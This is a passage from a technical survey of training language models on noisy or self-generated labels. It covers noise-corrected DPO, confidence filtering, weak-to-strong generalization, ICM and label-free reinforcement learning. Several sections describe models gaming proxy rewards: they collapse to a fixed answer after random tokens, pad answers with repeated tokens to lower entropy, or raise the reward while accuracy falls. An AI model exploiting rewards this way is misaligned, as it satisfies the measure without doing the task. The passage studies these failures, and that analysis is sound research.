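If marks flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the reversed terms cancel on average, leaving the loss on clean marks. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the two weights are 1.33 and −0.33. The table shows a pair the model already ranks correctly, with a margin of 2. Positive numbers mean the margin widens in favour of the better answer, and clean marks would give 0.12.

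| Loss | Push from a correct mark | Push from a flipped mark | Average with 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.12 | −0.88 | −0.08 |
| Label smoothing | −0.08 | −0.68 | −0.20 |
| Noise-corrected | 0.45 | −1.21 | 0.12 |

The corrected loss recovers exactly the average update that clean labels would give. However, its updates from individual pairs are larger, and their spread is 1.67 times that of plain DPO, so it needs about 2.8 times as many pairs for the same precision. The loss on a single pair also has no lower bound, so a model that can memorise individual pairs can keep lowering the loss without learning anything general.

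All of this assumes that the developer knows the flip rate, which developers seldom do. If the developer sets $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the true rate is 30%, the corrected loss behaves as if 17% of the marks were still flipped. If the true rate is 10%, the correction is too large. Even the average loss then has no lower bound, so training widens the margins without limit.

Knowing the error rate would not be enough either, because judges and classifiers rarely make errors at random. Suppose a judge makes the same double-counting mistake as the model in the divisibility example. It will prefer 28 to 24 every time, but it may be almost always right on other questions, so its overall error rate can still be 20%. On the questions it always gets wrong, no flips cancel out, and at the start of training the corrected loss pushes towards the wrong answer with a force of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for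 plain DPO. People can estimate an average error rate of 20% to within about six points by checking 200 randomly chosen pairs, but to find the kinds of question on which the judge is always wrong, they need correct labels for each kind.

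## Using confidence to choose, weight and soften labels

People cannot check every label, so developers often use the labeling model's confidence as a guide to whether a label is wrong. They may discard low-confidence labels, give them less weight in training, or replace a plain "yes" with a probability. These methods reduce the harm from errors the model is unsure about, but not from errors it makes with full confidence.

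### Keeping only the confident labels

The simplest rule is the filter from the previous section with confidence as the score, so training uses a pseudo-label only if its confidence reaches a cut-off. Suppose a model labels 1,000 questions. It gives 500 of them a confidence of at least 0.9 and gets 25 of those wrong. Another 300 have a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9, with 60 wrong, and the last 200 fall below 0.7, with 100 wrong. Of the 1,000 questions, 250 are hard, with 20 in the top band, 90 in the middle and 140 at the bottom. In the top band, 15 of the 25 errors are double-counting mistakes, like the one that produced 28 instead of 24 in the divisibility example. The model makes this mistake every time, with high confidence.

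| Cut-off | Labels kept | Wrong | Error rate | Hard questions among those kept | Double-counting share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 185 | 18.5% | 25% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 85 | 10.6% | 14% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 4% | 60% |

The stricter cut-off lowers the error rate, but it also removes 230 of the 250 hard questions and keeps every double-counting error. The remaining errors are fewer but more alike, and a model can learn a consistent mistake much more easily than several unrelated ones.

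In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tried keeping only the most confident 5% to 20% of small models' labels in each class. Although the small models' confidence was generally well calibrated, this filtering helped only when the labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, and it stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Presumably, at that accuracy, losing the data hurt more than removing its errors helped.

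Leaving hard questions out of training can hurt even when every label is correct. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with the right solutions. The models improved on the test puzzles overall, but on the hard ones they did no better than without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On language tasks, models generally learned more from the same number of examples when some were harder, although the largest models often did well after training only on easy ones.

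A threshold also depends on how the developer measures confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to models from two families. The confidence that the models stated along with their answers separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Agreement with three further samples did much worse (0.765 and 0.790). All the extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. No threshold on agreement can remove these unanimous errors without also removing every correct answer.

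Rewording the request for a confidence score, with the answers held fixed, changed the scores by 0.043 to 0.084 on average and moved 4% to 9% of the decisions across a cut-off of 0.8. The sample is small, but choosing between cut-offs of 0.80 and 0.85 probably requires more precision than these scores have.

### Soft labels, and losses that hold confidence back

A soft label uses the teacher model's probabilities as the target. If the teacher gives "true" a probability of 0.7, the target is 0.7 for "true" and 0.3 for "false". For a student that already gives "true" 0.9, a hard "true" label produces an upward push of 0.1, while the soft label produces a downward push of 0.2. If the teacher is well calibrated, 70% of such items are true, so soft labels produce the same average update as correct labels would. If the teacher is overconfident, the student learns that overconfidence. A developer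 can correct for this by raising the temperature. Setting $T=2$ turns 0.7 into 0.60, whereas $T=0.5$ would sharpen it to 0.84.

Soft labels help when they come from a different model. But a model that trains on its own unaltered probabilities learns nothing, as the gradient formula showed, so self-labelling has to select or sharpen the labels.

Developers can also change the loss and leave the labels alone. With $p$ as the probability of the labelled answer, three such losses are

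$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p, \qquad L_{\text{trunc}} = \begin{cases}-\log p & \text{if } p \le c\\ 0 & \text{if } p > c\end{cases}, \qquad L_{\text{gen}} = \frac{1-p^{q}}{q}$$

Lin and colleagues introduced the focal loss in 2017 for finding objects in images. It shrinks the loss on examples that the model already gets right with confidence. Truncated cross-entropy ignores those examples. The generalised cross-entropy of Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) reduces the influence of labels that the model finds unlikely. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the labelled answer's logit.

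| Probability of the label | Cross-entropy | Focal, $\gamma=2$ | Truncated, $c=0.8$ | Generalised, $q=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

Focal loss and truncated cross-entropy both limit the model's confidence. On yes-or-no questions where a label is right 80% of the time, a model trained with cross-entropy settles at a probability of 0.8 for that label, while one trained with focal loss at $\gamma=2$ settles at 0.63. Truncated cross-entropy stops raising a label's probability once it passes $c$.

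A loss that holds the student's confidence down does not necessarily protect it from wrong labels, though. If the student already favours the right answer, it gives another model's wrong label a low probability, as in the bottom row. In that case, the focal loss pushes the student towards the mistake harder than ordinary cross-entropy does. Generalised cross-entropy pushes only a fifth as hard as cross-entropy, but it also slows learning from correct labels that the student considers unlikely. Burns and colleagues tried this loss on labels from small models and found no improvement over cross-entropy.

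These techniques can also cancel each other out. A developer who keeps only pseudo-labels with confidence above 0.9, then trains the same model with cross-entropy truncated at 0.9, has removed every example the model could learn from.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

Burns and colleagues studied how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. They used base models from the GPT-4 family, now several generations old, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

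To measure success, they compared the student with its teacher and with the same large model fine-tuned on correct labels:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

A teacher with 60% accuracy, a student with 72% and a ceiling of 80% give a recovered gap of 0.6. Students that simply trained on the weak labels nearly always beat their teachers, but they also copied some of the teachers' mistakes. To reduce the copying, Burns and colleagues added a second term, the auxiliary confidence loss:

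$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f_t)$$

Here $f$ is the student's probability of "yes", $f_w$ is the teacher's, and $\text{CE}(f, y)$ is the cross-entropy of the prediction $f$ against the target $y$. The hardened prediction $\hat f_t$ is 1 if $f$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The first term trains the student to match the teacher, and the second trains it to be more confident in its own current answer.

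The threshold adapts so that exactly half of each batch lies above it. Suppose the student gives four questions in a batch probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, all four would harden to "yes", and the student would drift towards predicting "yes" for everything. The adaptive threshold falls between 0.7 and 0.8, so two harden to "yes" and two to "no". This method assumes that half of the correct answers are "yes", and Burns and colleagues balanced the datasets to make this true. The adjustment usually made little difference but mattered a great deal in a few cases. Simpler confidence losses gave bad results without it, or when one class was much more common than the other.

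### Why the mixing weight starts at zero

The two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy with a blended target, $(1-\alpha)f_w + \alpha\hat f_t$. If the student predicts 0.9 and the teacher 0.3, training on the teacher's label alone lowers the student's logit with a gradient of 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target becomes 0.825 and the gradient shrinks to 0.075, so the student's prediction can stay different from the teacher's.

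The same arithmetic is dangerous at the start of training, when the student has not yet learned the task. Suppose the student's first guess is 0.6 and the teacher's correct label is 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.75$ the target is again 0.825, so training pushes the wrong guess up. If the threshold is 0.5, no label from the teacher can reverse this guess once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, because the blended target can no longer fall below 0.5. With a teacher's label of 0.3, the guess becomes irreversible once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.29. After that, only training on other questions or a change in the threshold can correct it.

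Burns and colleagues therefore raised $\alpha$ linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For the largest students, $\alpha$ passes 0.29 after about 8% of training, so they have that long to learn from the teacher before a first guess like this one becomes fixed. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), which extends the approach to several weak teachers, also describes a linear increase.

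### How much of the gap students recover

The results varied a great deal by task.

| Task | Gap recovered with weak labels alone | Improvement from the best-suited method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers; often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: median rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
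| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers; over 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size helped, especially for large students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Training first on the text of the replies added 10 to 20 points |

The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small, and it lowered performance on some datasets. This is expected, because rewarding the student's own predictions helps only if they are more accurate than the teacher's labels. Where the loss helped, students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes and gained less from early stopping.

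How easily a student can copy label errors seems to matter as much as how many there are. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with identical accuracy but different kinds of error. The student could average out random errors and became much more accurate than its labels, but it barely improved on the teacher when it could reproduce the teacher's reasoning exactly. In the most extreme test, they wrote the teacher's label into each prompt. Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap with plain training and 4.6% with the confidence loss, compared with around 20% and 80% on the original tasks.

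The main reason for caution about the headline figure is that GPT-4's pretraining did not teach it to imitate a small model's mistakes, whereas future models that learn from human text may predict human mistakes very well. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the pretraining data probably contained material much like the test tasks. They note that both differences could make the results too optimistic. They also checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, although they held out the largest model and about half of the language tasks. They present the methods as proofs of concept and do not recommend using them in deployed systems.

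*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) applied the confidence loss to models from the GPT-2 series and reported a slight gain, much smaller than the original one. This does not contradict the original result, because the later experiment used models far closer in size and set $\alpha = 0.2$ to keep small batches from making training unstable.

Reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of student and teacher in the formula, helped more consistently in the same paper:

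$$L_{\text{rev}} = -\sum_i f_i \log f_{w,i}$$

If the teacher gives an answer a probability of 0.7, ordinary cross-entropy trains the student towards 0.7, but the reverse loss keeps falling until the student reaches 1. The push on the student's logit is $0.85 f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the student's probability for that answer. This is 0.21 when $f = 0.5$ and less than 0.01 when $f = 0.01$. A student that confidently disagrees with the teacher therefore barely moves, without the need for hardened predictions or a mixing weight. As before, the drawback is that this also happens when the student is wrong.

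### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Other methods use no teacher and select labels from the model's own answers. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang and colleagues sampled several solutions to each question, took the majority answer as the pseudo-label, and fine-tuned the model on the solutions that reached that answer. The vote covers only the final answers, so solutions with false steps can still end up in the training data.

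*Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a multiple-choice question about the temperature of frozen water. One solution gives 0°C on the false grounds that the other options, including 32°C, are all boiling points. The answer is right and wins the vote, but training on the solution teaches the model that water boils at 32°C.

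Their method, CORE-PO, samples five solutions and asks the model whether the reasoning in each is correct. The probability of the reply "true" is the confidence in the reasoning. The method multiplies this by a similar score for the final answer, then uses solutions with higher and lower scores as the preferred and rejected halves of a DPO pair. (The loss as printed in the paper, $\log\sigma(-m)$, would push hardest on the pairs that the model already separates well and has no lower bound. It is presumably a misprint for the usual $-\log\sigma(m)$.)

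CORE-PO's gains over voting are modest and appear where lucky guesses are common. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.4% before training, 33.7% after training on majority votes and 35.5% with CORE-PO. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 30.6%, 34.3% and 37.5%. On the hardest MATH problems, where a model can rarely guess the answer, CORE-PO did no better than voting. Jang and colleagues tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters.

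They also ran an experiment with correct answers, using science questions from the ARC-Challenge set. Rewarding Llama only for correct answers raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 87.4%, but the share of solutions with sound reasoning, as judged by o4-mini, fell from 79.2% to 73.6%. The model had started to discuss every option at length and made mistakes about the ones it rejected. Adding confidence in the reasoning to the reward raised accuracy to 88.3% and the share of solutions with sound reasoning to 81.9%. Training on correct labels can therefore make reasoning worse if the labels cover only the answer.

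CORE-PO still trains the model on its own confidence, which rose faster than the quality of its reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, average confidence in the reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while the share of sound reasoning rose from 79.2% to 81.5%. The gap between them grew from about 5 percentage points to more than 13. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence can lead the method to reinforce wrong reasoning.

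### Weighting a model's verdicts on its own work

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, keep the doubtful labels but reduce their effect. In their system, COSE, a single model invents problems, checks that they make sense, solves them and judges the solutions. At each token of a verdict, the program computes

$$c_t = 1 - \frac{H(P_t)}{\log|V|}$$

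where $H(P_t)$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Averaging over the tokens gives $c_V$ for the check on the problem and $c_J$ for the judgement of the solution. The problem also receives a quality score $v$ from 0 to 1. The program then multiplies the update from each solution by

$$w = \text{clip}(v\,c_V\,c_J,\; 0.1,\; 1)$$

where clip keeps the result between 0.1 and 1. In one of the paper's illustrations, a correct solution about a train's speed gets $0.78 \times 0.91 \times 0.94 = 0.67$. In another, the model divides by the wrong rate in a problem about a leaking tank, and the judge half-heartedly approves. The product $0.51 \times 0.62 \times 0.31$ falls just below the floor, so the weight is 0.1 and the mistake counts for about a seventh as much as the correct solution.

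The formula seems unlikely to produce a confidence of 0.31. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, $\log|V|$ is about 11.9. A judge split evenly between "correct" and "incorrect" has an entropy of only 0.69 at that token, which gives a confidence of 0.94. Averaging over the routine words around it will usually bring the score closer to 1. A score of 0.31 would require the average entropy to match that of a choice among about 3,700 equally likely tokens. The quality score $v$ therefore probably accounts for most of the variation in the weights, which would also explain why Wei and colleagues got nearly the same results from five confidence formulas.

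The headline results are also hard to believe. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, supposedly went from 44% to 95% on MMLU and from 30% to 83% on GPQA. The small model that marked these answers, gpt-4.1-nano, also gave the larger Qwen3-4B 85% on GPQA before any training, which suggests lenient marking. On programming problems, where the benchmark runs the code to check it, average gains ranged from 0.3 to 4.2 points across four models. A rival system that took its feedback from a Python interpreter did better on two of the four models.

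The programming results do give some good evidence for the weighting. Llama-3.2-3B solved 54.0% of the problems before training and about 54.5% after training with COSE, but only 50.4% when Wei and colleagues removed the weights. Full-strength updates from the model's own verdicts apparently made it worse, and smaller updates prevented that, whether confidence or the quality score was responsible. Neither factor helps when the model confidently approves a wrong solution to a good problem, because that solution gets nearly full weight.

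### Searching for labels that predict one another

A model's confidence in one label can change a great deal once it sees how other examples are labelled. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use this to choose a whole set of labels together. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for the label set $D$ with the highest score

$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i\,|\,x_i,\, D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

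The sum measures how well a pretrained model predicts each label $y_i$ after seeing all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both marked true, or response A ranked above B and B above A.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest, and repairs any contradictions. If the score rises, the search keeps the change. If the score falls by $d$, it keeps the change with probability $\exp(-d/T)$, where $T$ starts at 10 and declines. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start and about a 1% chance after 2,560 steps.

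The search can revise earlier labels, so accuracy dropped only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong. But the search often got stuck when Wen and colleagues began with a label on every example, either random or the model's own first guess. The warm-up of $\alpha$ in the confidence loss prevents a similar lock-in.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the labels, using the 8-billion-parameter version for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other tasks. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

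| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's majority vote | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1 (correct labels) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this claim true, or a common misconception? | 92.0 (correct labels) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 (one person's label per pair) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 (correct labels) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

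On the last task, the human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so their labels would have limited the model's performance. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of results so close to those from training on correct labels. They repeated the work on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

They also used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another reward model gave these scores, so people might not have found the two assistants equally good.

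Labels from ICM worked better than equally accurate labels whose errors were random. This appears to conflict with Burns and colleagues' finding that random errors do the least harm. The amount of data may explain the difference. Burns and colleagues trained on thousands of examples, enough to average out random errors, while for this comparison Wen and colleagues put labelled examples in a prompt, which holds far fewer. ICM's errors may also do little harm because the model would have made many of them anyway.

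A coherent set of labels can still be wrong. If every example has the same label, each label is easy to predict from the others. When Wen and colleagues removed the contradiction penalty on the task of comparing replies, the search nearly always ended with every example labelled the same. Reversing every label in a set of comparisons also leaves it free of contradictions. Only the pretrained model's higher probability for the more natural labelling favours the correct version.

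Wen and colleagues built a task to expose this dependence. They imagined a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and used ICM to label which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance, because the model doesn't treat mentioning the sun as part of what makes a poem good. They conclude that the method can only elicit concepts already salient to the model. They also could not rule out that the public benchmarks were in Llama's pretraining data, though the data for the Claude assistant was not in Claude's.

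*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that covers ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labelling. It treats coherence as a regulariser that favours labellings the pretrained model can describe briefly, and it classes the full training pipeline as semi-supervised. It argues that no other available prior is closer than the pretrained model to the process that generated the data, so none gives a tighter worst-case guarantee. But the pretrained model may still be a poor guide to what a particular person wants. For the sun poems, a few pairs labelled by that person would supply information that no search over the model's own probabilities could find.

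## Rewarding a model for its own confidence or agreement

The search for coherent labels ends before fine-tuning begins, but in reinforcement learning without correct labels, a program computes new rewards after every update from the changed model's answers. Developers need only questions, and in published runs accuracy often rises as fast at first as it does with correct labels. If training continues, accuracy usually falls again, sometimes almost to zero.

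### Four rewards that need no answer key

TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewards agreement. The model samples $N$ solutions to a question $x$, and each solution $y$ scores 1 if its final answer matches the most common one:

$$r_{\text{maj}}(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\left[\text{ans}(y) = \text{maj}(\text{ans}(y_1),\dots,\text{ans}(y_N))\right]$$

Because the usual algorithms subtract the average reward, a question stops influencing the model once all its samples agree.

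The other three rewards come from token probabilities. Intuitor, a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues, uses self-certainty, and other methods use negative token entropy or the probability of the whole sequence. With $U$ as the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, the formulas are

$$r_{\text{cert}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\left[U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\right]$$

$$r_{\text{ent}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t H\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\right), \qquad r_{\text{prob}} = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})$$

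All three reward confidence, but self-certainty gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary, including those the model would almost never generate. With a vocabulary of three tokens, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give a self-certainty of 0.93. Changing the probabilities to 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001 raises self-certainty to 2.01, although the top token's probability is the same. Entropy falls only from 0.39 to 0.33.

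### What a full step does to the odds

He and colleagues work out the effect of the majority-vote reward on a single question. In the formula for the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, a reward of 1 or 0 gives solutions ending in the majority answer a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ and all others a factor of 1, before rescaling. If $p$ is the total probability of the majority answer, a full step to the optimum gives

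$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad 1-p' = \frac{1-p}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Dividing one by the other removes the denominator:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

So each full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time, the correct answer 35% of the time and other wrong answers 5% of the time, with $\beta = 1$.

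| Full steps | Odds of the majority answer | Wrong majority | Correct answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 1 | 4.1 | 80% | 17% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| 3 | 30.1 | 97% | 3% | 0.4% |

After three steps, the model almost never gives the correct answer, though that answer is still seven times as likely as the other minority answers combined. If the 60% answer had been correct, the same three steps would have raised the model's accuracy to 97%.

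He and colleagues prove that repeating this step sharpens the model toward always giving its initial majority answer. The probability of all other answers is multiplied at each step by a factor approaching $e^{-1/\beta}$ (0.37 in the example). They sketch a similar argument for the entropy and probability rewards, and note that self-certainty needs separate treatment because a more probable answer does not always have higher self-certainty.

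### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem requires the majority answer to stay the same throughout training. The experiments usually take the vote over eight samples. If the model gives three answers with probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, the 35% answer wins about 23% of such votes, with ties settled by a coin toss, and each win trains the model toward that answer instead of the 60% one. He et al. checked the assumption on four problems with 1,024 samples each, which removes most of this noise. The leading answers started at only 7% to 15%, never lost the lead, and reached 98.5% or more within 50 steps.

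The theorem's main statement also assumes only that the majority answer's probability rises at every step. This doesn't guarantee that the probability approaches 100%, since a sequence such as 60%, 65%, 67.5%, 68.75% can rise forever without passing 70%. The proof in the appendix makes the stronger assumption that every update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of a full step. The probability then does approach 100%, but near the end each step may leave as much as a fraction $1-\eta(1-e^{-1/\beta})$ of the remaining gap. With $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, that fraction is 0.94, compared with 0.37 for full steps.

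The derivation also measures each step from the current model, whereas the usual objective keeps the reference model fixed. With a fixed reference, the multiplication happens only once, and the model in the example settles at 80%. The default runs fit neither version because they have no KL penalty. This makes $\beta$ zero, so $e^{1/\beta}$ has no finite value, and the learning rate and the number of updates determine how fast the model changes. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the pressure on a question but little information about its speed in these experiments.

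Its endpoint is more useful for testing. If the trained model gave the initial majority answer to every question, its accuracy would equal that of the base model's majority vote. Experiments have found accuracy both above that level and far below it.

### Parity with correct labels, then collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three contests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023). Early in training, the majority-vote reward did at least as well as correct labels. Performance later declined under nearly all the settings they tried, and even the most stable combination of settings collapsed at around 1,000 steps, about four passes through the data.

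Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found much the same with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 32 samples per question. When they trained on the MATH problems or on older AIME problems, majority-vote training roughly matched the best accuracy of correct-label training on held-out contests. On the harder DAPO set, majority-vote training peaked at about 75% of the final performance with correct labels. This happened after 400 to 600 steps of 16 questions each, before the model had seen the whole dataset once, and accuracy then fell. Accuracy also fell on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

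The collapsed model wrote an essentially random string of tokens and then the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy is optimal under the reward, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. It is also far less accurate than the theorem's endpoint, where the model would give each question its own majority answer and get many of them right.

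*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable verifiers, lists several other studies in which majority-vote training collapsed. In one, the accuracy of the sampled answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

### Short answers, repetition and slow decline

The way a run fails depends on the reward. He and colleagues tuned five rewards separately and trained the same model with each.

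Rewarding the model for sequence probability, which penalises length, made its answers too short. He et al. suggest that averaging the log-probability over tokens would probably reduce this bias. But that average was another of their five rewards, and it led to repetition, as did token entropy. A model can improve either average by adding predictable tokens. For example, if ten tokens of real reasoning have an entropy of 1.0 each and the model adds ninety repeated tokens at 0.01, the average entropy falls from 1.0 to 0.11 without any change to the reasoning.

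Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. Majority voting declined slowly partly because its reward depends only on the final answer, so shortening or padding the solution does not directly raise the reward. Self-certainty is a partial exception to the claim that every method eventually fails, because it often stayed stable in the hyperparameter sweep, though without improving much.

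Zhang and colleagues, in *No Free Lunch* (2025), offer an explanation for the rise and fall that He and colleagues summarise. Early on, the model learns to format its answers correctly. Later, training suppresses the uncertain transitional words that help it reason, and accuracy drops. He and colleagues object that this does not predict which models will fail. Base models start with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions, so they should have more of this useful uncertainty, yet they collapse sooner. In one comparison, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version improved first and collapsed later.

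### From one problem to thousands

The sharpening account works well on single problems. He and colleagues trained a separate copy of their model on each of 25 problems from MATH-500 for 100 epochs, using average log-probability as the reward. Training changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct in only 3 of the 25 cases, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the other 22, it raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

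The effects on other problems were less predictable. The team then trained the model on six problems, one at a time, for which the highest-reward sample was usually wrong. Two problems outside the training set still went from wrong to right. The same two had become correct in the first experiment, where the highest-reward samples were usually right, so the model was probably already close to solving them. It is still odd that strengthening a wrong answer to one problem should lead the model to the right answer to another, and the single-question theorem doesn't explain it.

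In another experiment, dataset size affected whether training collapsed. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems, drawn from sets of 32 to 16,384. Runs with sets of 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more consistently collapsed. Repeats with three random seeds gave the same result for the sets of 32 and 512. The stable runs were the ones that repeated problems most, since each problem came up 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest.

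He and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a few problems memorises them without changing much elsewhere. The model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of only 0.057 from its starting point, about half that of the model trained on 512. Shafayat and colleagues add that, with a small set, the model soon gives the same answer in every sample for every question, and the updates stop. A large dataset still has questions on which more agreement would raise the reward. Training on a small set may therefore look stable partly because it has ended.

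The harshest test used 32 training problems, chosen because the base model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of 64 votes. A few early training steps had one or two correct majority labels, and no step after 100 had any. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. With so few correct labels, these gains cannot have come from learning the right answers to the training problems.

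### Better than the base model's majority vote

The clearest evidence against a "sharpening only" reading comes from an experiment in which He et al. ran TTRL on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 for 100 epochs, without the answers. They compared the trained model's accuracy on single samples with the accuracy of the base model's majority vote over 1,024 samples.

| Model | Majority vote before training | Single-sample accuracy after training |
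|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

More samples would barely change the first column, so these models did better than sharpening their answers to each question would allow. The gains are about three and a half problems for the smaller model and five for the larger. Shafayat and colleagues compared votes before and after training and found a more limited gain.

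Learning the answer format is unlikely to explain all of this. It can raise single-sample accuracy a lot, but a vote over 1,024 samples can be right even when many of them are badly formatted. Part of the explanation may be that wrong labels do less damage than they seem to. *Checking the Checkers* cites a run in which only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. If all eight sampled answers to a question are wrong and only two of them match, the vote wrongly rewards those two but correctly gives the other six nothing. Zhu and colleagues showed that penalising wrong answers can improve a model even if it is never rewarded for correct ones. The 92% figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because many of the correct rewards are zeros given to scattered wrong answers on hard questions.

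Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give a more general answer. A training step adds up the gradients from many questions and applies the sum to the shared weights. With batches of 64 to 128 questions, they estimate that a question's own gradient causes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. So a wrong label has little effect on the model's output on its own question, and the damage depends on whether the errors from many wrong labels push the weights in a common direction.

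Let $B$ be the number of questions in the batch and $\varepsilon$ the share with a wrong majority. Let $s_e$ and $s_g$ be the typical sizes of the label errors and of the correct gradients, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ the average alignment between pairs of each. Relative to the correct update, the part of the majority-vote update that points sideways has size $R$, where

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

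Suppose 40% of the majority answers are wrong, the errors are as large as the correct gradients, and $\rho_g = 0.02$, close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured on Qwen3-4B-Base. If the errors share no direction, $R$ is 0.26 with 256 questions and 0.04 with 10,000. If they are as aligned as the correct gradients, $R$ is 0.45 with 256 questions and never falls below 0.4, however many questions are used.

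On five Qwen and Llama models, the errors of majority voting were about as unrelated as those of random rewards. After correction for sampling noise, the average majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the correct one. Wilson and colleagues also deliberately corrupted correct labels. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the update kept its direction, with a corrected cosine of 1.01 (1 means the same direction, and small excesses are sampling error). When they flipped the same share but targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, the cosine fell to 0.29. When they flipped 31% by the same rule, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

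Self-certainty falls short on this measure because it favours the same kind of answer on every question. Its cosine similarity with the correct update was 0.90 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, or 0.97 after adjusting for length. On two instruction-tuned Llama models, the length-adjusted version reached only 0.76 to 0.79.

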